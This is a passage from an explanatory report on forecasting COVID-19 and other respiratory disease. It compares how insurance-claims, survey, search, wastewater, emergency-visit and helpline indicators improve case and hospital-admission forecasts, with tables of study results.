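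The indicators came from the database described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021). It holds more than 170 series from 12 sources and stores every version of each figure with its publication date, which made the vintage tests possible. One source is a survey run with Facebook that received about 50,000 responses a day.

| Indicator | What it measures | Result in forecasts of case rates |
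|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19, from insurance claims | Share of outpatient visits | Among the two largest gains at short horizons |
| COVID-like symptoms, from the same claims | Share of outpatient visits | About the same as the AR |
| COVID-like symptoms, from other health systems' claims | Share of outpatient visits | Among the two largest gains at short horizons |
| Survey | Share of people who know someone sick in their community | Decent gain, and the largest at the longest horizons |
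| Google searches | Searches about loss of smell or taste | Decent gain, and the only one on average when cases were rising |

Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles, so McDonald and colleagues scored the whole predicted range. They used the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For each interval, it adds a penalty for the interval's width to a penalty for how far the outcome falls outside it. An 80 percent interval from 10 to 30 cases gets a penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4 for its width, and an outcome of 35 adds 2 × 5 = 10.

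The gains were modest. At the shortest horizons, the best model improved by about 20 percent on a forecast that repeats the latest value, but this fell to about 10 percent at 21 days. The AR alone provided part of that improvement, and the indicators' extra gain over the AR also generally shrank as the horizon lengthened, as one would expect from a measure with a short lead.

The survey and claims data came out later than the case counts, so speed cannot explain these gains. The indicators may have moved ahead of the case counts, because people feel ill, search online and see a doctor before a positive test enters the official count. They also measured the outbreak independently of the testing system. Because case counts were noisy, this second measurement could improve the estimate of the outbreak's current level. By contrast, the noisy copy of the unemployment rate in the earlier example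 was useless because the regression already contained the exact rate.

The state-level results fit this explanation. McDonald and colleagues found that the benefit of the indicators was less clear for whole states, where counts are larger and less noisy and the AR model does better on its own.

To check whether the extra inputs helped for reasons unrelated to what those inputs measured, they also replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history and repeated every forecast. The fake indicators gave essentially no improvement over the AR. Estimation error was a minor issue, because each regression estimated at most seven coefficients from 6,426 rows (21 days of data from all 306 regions). Those rows are far from independent, since neighbouring days share most of their data, but they still give much more information than any single region could.

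### When cases rise, fall or hold steady

Most of the five indicators were least useful when cases were about to rise, which is when a health department most needs a warning. McDonald and colleagues classed a region as rising if its cases had grown by at least 25 percent in a week, falling if they had dropped by more than 20 percent, and flat otherwise. The indicators helped mostly in flat and falling periods. In rising periods all the models did worse, typically predicting too few cases, and the two claims-based indicators of COVID-like symptoms could make forecasts worse than the AR model's.

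One possible reason is that the indicators led cases less when cases were rising. McDonald and colleagues measured how far each indicator led cases over short windows and found that the lead was more pronounced when cases were flat or falling. The gain in accuracy was also most closely related to the lead in falling periods and least in rising ones.

Google searches were the exception, but this is the study's least secure result. The test ignored the publication delay of at least a week, which is a large part of any lead that searches could have, so the gain in upswings would probably have been smaller in practice. The search data were also missing for about two thirds of regions on average, and McDonald and colleagues set the missing values to zero.

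They also predicted "hotspots", regions where cases would grow by at least 25 percent in a week. About 27 percent of region-days qualified. The same two claims indicators helped most, and the third, which had added almost nothing to the case forecasts, helped nearly as much. It probably did better here because logistic regression limits the effect of an erratic input on the predicted probability, while an ordinary forecast passes it on in full.

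### What revised data would have shown

McDonald and colleagues repeated the study with the final, corrected data, and accuracy appeared as much as 10 percent better. That is a large bias when the best model beats a flat-line forecast by only 10 to 20 percent.

The corrected data also changed how the indicators ranked. The two indicators of COVID-like symptoms, drawn from different insurance claims, performed almost equally on final data. On vintage data, one gave a large gain and the other almost none, because the second was revised more heavily as late claims came in. A health department that chose its indicators from the corrected history could easily have picked the wrong one. The forecasts might improve if a separate model first estimated the final values of the latest claims figures, but McDonald and colleagues did not try this.

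The paper reported no formal significance results for the main comparison, and all its data come from seven months of 2020, before vaccines and home tests were widespread. There is strong evidence that the indicators helped in that period, but weaker evidence that they would help in others.

### Wastewater and hospital admissions

Official forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions usually run one to four weeks ahead, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Wastewater data seems well suited to this range because it includes people who never take a test and gives some warning before admissions. Two recent studies that compared forecasts with and without it reached different conclusions about its value.

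Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, used data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The viral load in wastewater had a correlation of 0.81 with hospital admissions on the same day and 0.86 with admissions eight days later. The researchers then forecast the next seven days of admissions in 68 separate test weeks.

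| Model | Error from admissions history alone | Error with wastewater added |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.76% | 5.42% |
| Ridge regression | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| Linear regression | 8.47% | 8.50% |
| Random forest | 8.54% | 6.62% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 8.68% | 7.33% |

The most accurate forecast used no wastewater data. Adding wastewater data cut the random forest's error by 22 percent, but the forest was still much less accurate than the simple ARIMA. As with the river gauge, an indicator looks most useful when the history-only forecast is weak. A random forest that used only wastewater data had an error of 6.66 percent, so the data contained plenty of information about admissions, but most of it was already in the admissions series.

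Two features of the test favoured admissions history. The admissions figure was a seven-day average, so a forecast for tomorrow already contained six known days, and forecasts across the whole week contained three on average. The test also assumed that both series were complete and up to date, which removed wastewater's head start from faster reporting. Radermacher and colleagues acknowledge that this head start could make wastewater more valuable in practice. The result is therefore good evidence that an eight-day lead adds little within the first week when admissions data are prompt, but weaker evidence about the second or third week.

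Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, forecast further ahead, using weekly admissions in Virginia from October 2021 to December 2023. In their main model, admissions and wastewater each depend on the last two weeks of both. They smoothed the wastewater series first and refitted the model every week on a short window, because the relation between the two kept changing. Wastewater mostly led admissions by one or two weeks during surges, but at other times the lead weakened or reversed.

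They compared it with an ARIMA on admissions alone and an ARIMAX, which adds wastewater as an input. The table shows how often the outcome four weeks ahead fell within each model's 95 percent interval.

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA, history only | ARIMAX with wastewater | Two-variable model with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64% | 32% | 82% |
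| Decline | 225 | 56% | 43% | 73% |
| All | 420 | 51% | 43% | 71% |

The two-variable model was clearly better, including in surges, but wastewater may explain only part of the improvement. The ARIMAX used the same data, yet it did no better than the history-only ARIMA in surges and much worse otherwise. It had to forecast the wastewater series before it could forecast admissions, so Ashley's condition applies. The history-only ARIMA is also a weak baseline, since its 95 percent intervals missed about half of the outcomes. Wider intervals would have raised its coverage without any new information. A fairer test would drop wastewater from the two-variable model and change nothing else. The 420 forecasts cover just 70 weeks in five regions and the state as a whole, which is the sum of the five.

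Adiga and colleagues also simulated late reporting. When the wastewater figures were one or two weeks late, the two-variable model lost some accuracy but still scored better than the ARIMA.

CDC reports a similar pattern for surges in a preliminary analysis of the 2022–2023 season in a few places. Its model estimates recent infections from admissions and wastewater, projects them forward and converts them into admissions. It captured changes in trend better than similar models without wastewater. By contrast, most of the indicators McDonald and colleagues tested helped least when cases were rising. The data may explain the difference. Insurance claims are incomplete for weeks and tend to be revised most when activity is changing, while wastewater samples don't depend on claims being filed. This is a guess, because these studies didn't compare the two kinds of indicator side by side.

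Other positive results rest on easier comparisons. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19* (2023) found that wastewater predicted admissions better than case data did, but past admissions are the harder benchmark. Gains can also vary by place: *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* describes a study in which case forecasts improved on a naive baseline by 21 percent at one site and negligibly at the other.

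### Doctor visits, emergency rooms and helplines

Data from doctors and emergency rooms have a shorter lead over hospital admissions than sewage data do. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tested outpatient visits for flu-like illness as an extra input for forecasting flu hospitalizations one to four weeks ahead. Adding the visits lowered the average error over the four weeks for nearly all the model types.

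Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026), in *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, included emergency visits, tests and vaccinations among the candidate inputs for forecasts of hospital admissions in South Carolina. They chose the inputs separately for each horizon because a predictor's value may change as the horizon lengthens. They then forecast total admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus, both directly and by adding up three separate forecasts, and compared the two methods.

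| Weeks ahead | Average error, sum of three forecasts | Average error, direct forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 206 | 184 |
| 4 | 218 | 156 |

Errors, measured in admissions per week, double between the first week and the second with both methods, so most of the advantage of knowing current conditions disappears quickly. Both methods had access to emergency-visit data, so this comparison measures the effect of the choice of target but not how much those visits contributed. The direct forecast's error was also lower at four weeks than at two, though a longer test period would probably reverse this.

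A fast measure can help more when the official series is poor. *Integrating Individual-Level Syndromic Surveillance Data Into Infectious Disease Modeling for COVID-19 Forecasting* added symptoms reported to Sweden's national health helpline to an epidemic model. Early in the pandemic, when few people could get a test and reports came late, the model did relatively badly without the helpline data, and adding them reduced its errors. The benefit may have become less evident once testing was well established.
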